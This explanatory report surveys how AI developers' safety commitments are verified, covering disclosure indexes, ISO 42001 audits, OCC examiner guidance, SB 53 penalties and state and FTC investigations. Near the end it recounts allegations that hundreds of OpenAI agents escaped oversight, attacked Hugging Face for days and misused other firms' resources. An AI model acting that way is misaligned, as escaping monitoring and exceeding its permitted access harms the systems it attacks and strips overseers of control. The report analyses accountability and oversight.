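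Researchers have so far mainly compared companies' promises with what the companies publish. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched the safety frameworks, model cards and other public documents of more than a dozen companies for passages relevant to each safety and security measure in the third draft of the EU Code. For most measures, they found relevant quotations from at least five companies.

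This is useful evidence against the complaint that the Code demands things no developer has thought of, but as Stelling and colleagues point out, it does not show that developers comply. A company that writes "we monitor our models after release" supplies a relevant quotation even if it does no monitoring.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, set a higher bar by looking for evidence of what companies had done. Sixteen companies had made eight commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024, on topics such as adversarial testing, security and public reporting. The researchers divided these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for proof in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole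 team settled the rest.

The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest (83.3%) and Apple lowest (13.3%), though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. A zero means the researchers found no adequate public proof, so a company that did the work privately scores the same as one that did nothing.

That matters most for the security of model weights, where secrecy can be legitimate and the scores were lowest. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results. Only the lower figure fits the companies' individual scores. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero and none scored above two-thirds, so the average can't exceed 21%.

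Companies could also earn points without doing anything. Eight of the 16 made no audio or image models and still received full marks for watermarking such content. Even a deserved point doesn't show that the commitment had any effect, because the company might have done the work anyway. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that companies report after six months on what they did for each commitment and whether they changed their behaviour.

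*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of an index that measures disclosure directly, scored 13 developers on 100 indicators. The average score was about 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The fall since 2024 is hard to interpret because the researchers changed the indicators and added new companies, but some developers did stop disclosing some information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

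Two of the gaps they found are especially relevant to whether a strategy was applied. First, companies were especially secretive about how people use their models after release and with what effects, and evidence that a mitigation works would have to come from that information. Second, no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, which matters because a model trained on a safety test's questions may pass the test without being safe.

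Seven of the companies prepared their own reports for the index, and the researchers collected the information on the other six. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, so the index partly measures how much effort a company puts into disclosure.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers conduct as well as documents. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators, evidence up to 3 June 2026 and a survey that five of the companies answered. The table gives the overall grades and those for two of the areas, frameworks and current harms. The framework grades mostly concern what companies have written, while the grades for current harms cover results on safety benchmarks, responses to incidents, privacy, watermarking and military work.

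| Company | Safety frameworks | Current harms | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B− | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | C− | D− | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− | C− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | C− | D− |
| xAI | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D− | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The companies at the top and bottom do about equally well on safety frameworks and current harms, but those in the middle don't. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no published safety framework, yet both did better on current harms than Meta, whose framework earned a C−. This suggests that a company's conduct can be better or worse than its documents indicate, but the evidence is weak because there are only nine companies and safety frameworks seldom cover things like privacy or military contracts.

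The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. The other three studies also depend mainly on companies' own statements. A developer can therefore do badly in these studies because it works in secret, or do well because it exaggerates. To find out which is the case, outsiders need access to the company's internal records or the power to demand them.

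### Certificates, reviews and bank examiners

A company that wants ISO/IEC 42001 certification hires a certification body, which normally audits it in two stages. Auditors first read the documents to see whether the management system is complete. They then interview staff and examine records to see whether the company follows it. The certificate usually lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year. Certification goes beyond the studies of public documents because outside auditors examine internal records.

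Auditors look only at samples, however. If a company skipped its monthly review in three months out of twelve, an auditor who picks three months at random has about a 62% chance of finding at least one missing review. If the company chooses which months to show, the chance is practically zero. A certificate may also cover only part of the firm, so a hospital that buys the dosing tool should check that the certificate's stated scope includes that product.

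An outside review of a safety framework may assess its text or the company's adherence to it. The Future of Life Institute reviewed the text of companies' frameworks, using indicators from SaferAI, a non-profit that rates them. It found that even the more complete frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority to make decisions. It recommends that Google DeepMind establish an independent audit and that Meta create a way to audit its framework. To assess adherence, a reviewer needs the company's cooperation, which METR had when it reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage.

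Working with a company can compromise a reviewer who depends on it for money or future access. In its survey, the institute therefore asks developers about their financial, governance and commercial ties to each outside evaluator. Developers report these ties themselves, but an evaluator can contradict a false answer.

Bank supervisors don't need an invitation to examine a bank. On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued a guide for examiners on how banks use "super intelligence", its new name for AI. The guide has sixteen components under six headings. Under the last heading, assurance, it calls for evidence that controls on AI systems and agents "continue to operate effectively". This heading covers testing, documentation and auditability, outside suppliers, and internal audit with independent challenge.

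Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) suggests that, before deploying an agent and after any material change, a bank might record the agent's purpose, who may start it, which data it may use, what it may do, and when a person should review or suspend it. If an agent may pay invoices of up to $5,000, for example, an examiner could search the payment log for larger amounts and ask who approved each one. If nobody has ever stopped a payment, either the agent has made no mistakes or nobody has been watching. Submitting a false invoice as a test would help to show which is true.

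How closely examiners look should depend on what could go wrong, not on how advanced the technology is. The OCC notes that a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts.

The guide contains no enforceable requirements, as Morrison Foerster points out, and under the August rule examiners should give documentation less weight than material financial risks. The two positions are compatible if examiners treat records as evidence about those risks. A bank that can't show that its payment agent stays within its limit may lose money, so its problem is more serious than poor recordkeeping.

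The OCC prepared the guide with the help of AI, and a person then reviewed, edited and approved it. Banks can write their documentation the same way, so examiners have good reason to compare that documentation with the logs.

### Penalties and alleged breaches

Only California's attorney general can enforce SB 53's penalties, which increase with severity up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer just above the law's $500 million threshold, and 0.005% for one with revenue of $20 billion. The EU's 3% ceiling would allow a $600 million fine for the larger developer. The investigation and the publicity would probably hurt a large developer more than the Californian fine.

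SB 53 may have faced its first public test within six weeks of taking effect. In February 2026, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed this and told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it complied with frontier safety laws.

In September the Midas Project alleged more broadly that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times. According to Forlini, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework commits the company to assigning each new model separate risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

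OpenAI again said it was confident of its compliance. It pointed to its system cards and to the Preparedness Framework, under which it had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra. This is a reasonable answer for cyberattacks, where OpenAI rated Astra at the highest level, but a poor one for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the framework does not assess.

If critics alleged that OpenAI had never made tier decisions, OpenAI could produce its decision for each model, dated before that model's release and supported by the test results available at the time. Decisions written after the allegation would prove little.

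*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not apply to the Hugging Face break-in. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, calls this a mistake.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into OpenAI in August and served the company with a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company in November. ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026) quotes his charge that OpenAI "endangered the public".

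*Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from the California Attorney General's Office, relies on the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws and alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. Yet hundreds of its agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learnt of this only when Hugging Face told it. The state also claims that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped and were misusing other companies' resources.

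These allegations are unproven, but internal records could largely settle them. If staff had overseen the tests constantly, OpenAI should have monitoring logs for those days, including alerts and responses to them. Missing records are usually weak evidence of a lack of oversight, because companies lose or delete files for innocent reasons. They would be stronger evidence here, because constant oversight would almost certainly have left some records. OpenAI has acknowledged that it was not running its monitoring on the model.

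The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can also compel companies to hand over such records. CBS News (2026) reported in October, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, that the agency was looking for possible violations of that law. It had reportedly demanded documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

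The FTC is using its general power over unfair or deceptive practices, so it doesn't need a federal AI safety law to compare what a company told its customers with what its staff did. The demands are not findings that either company broke the law. Anthropic has warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models.
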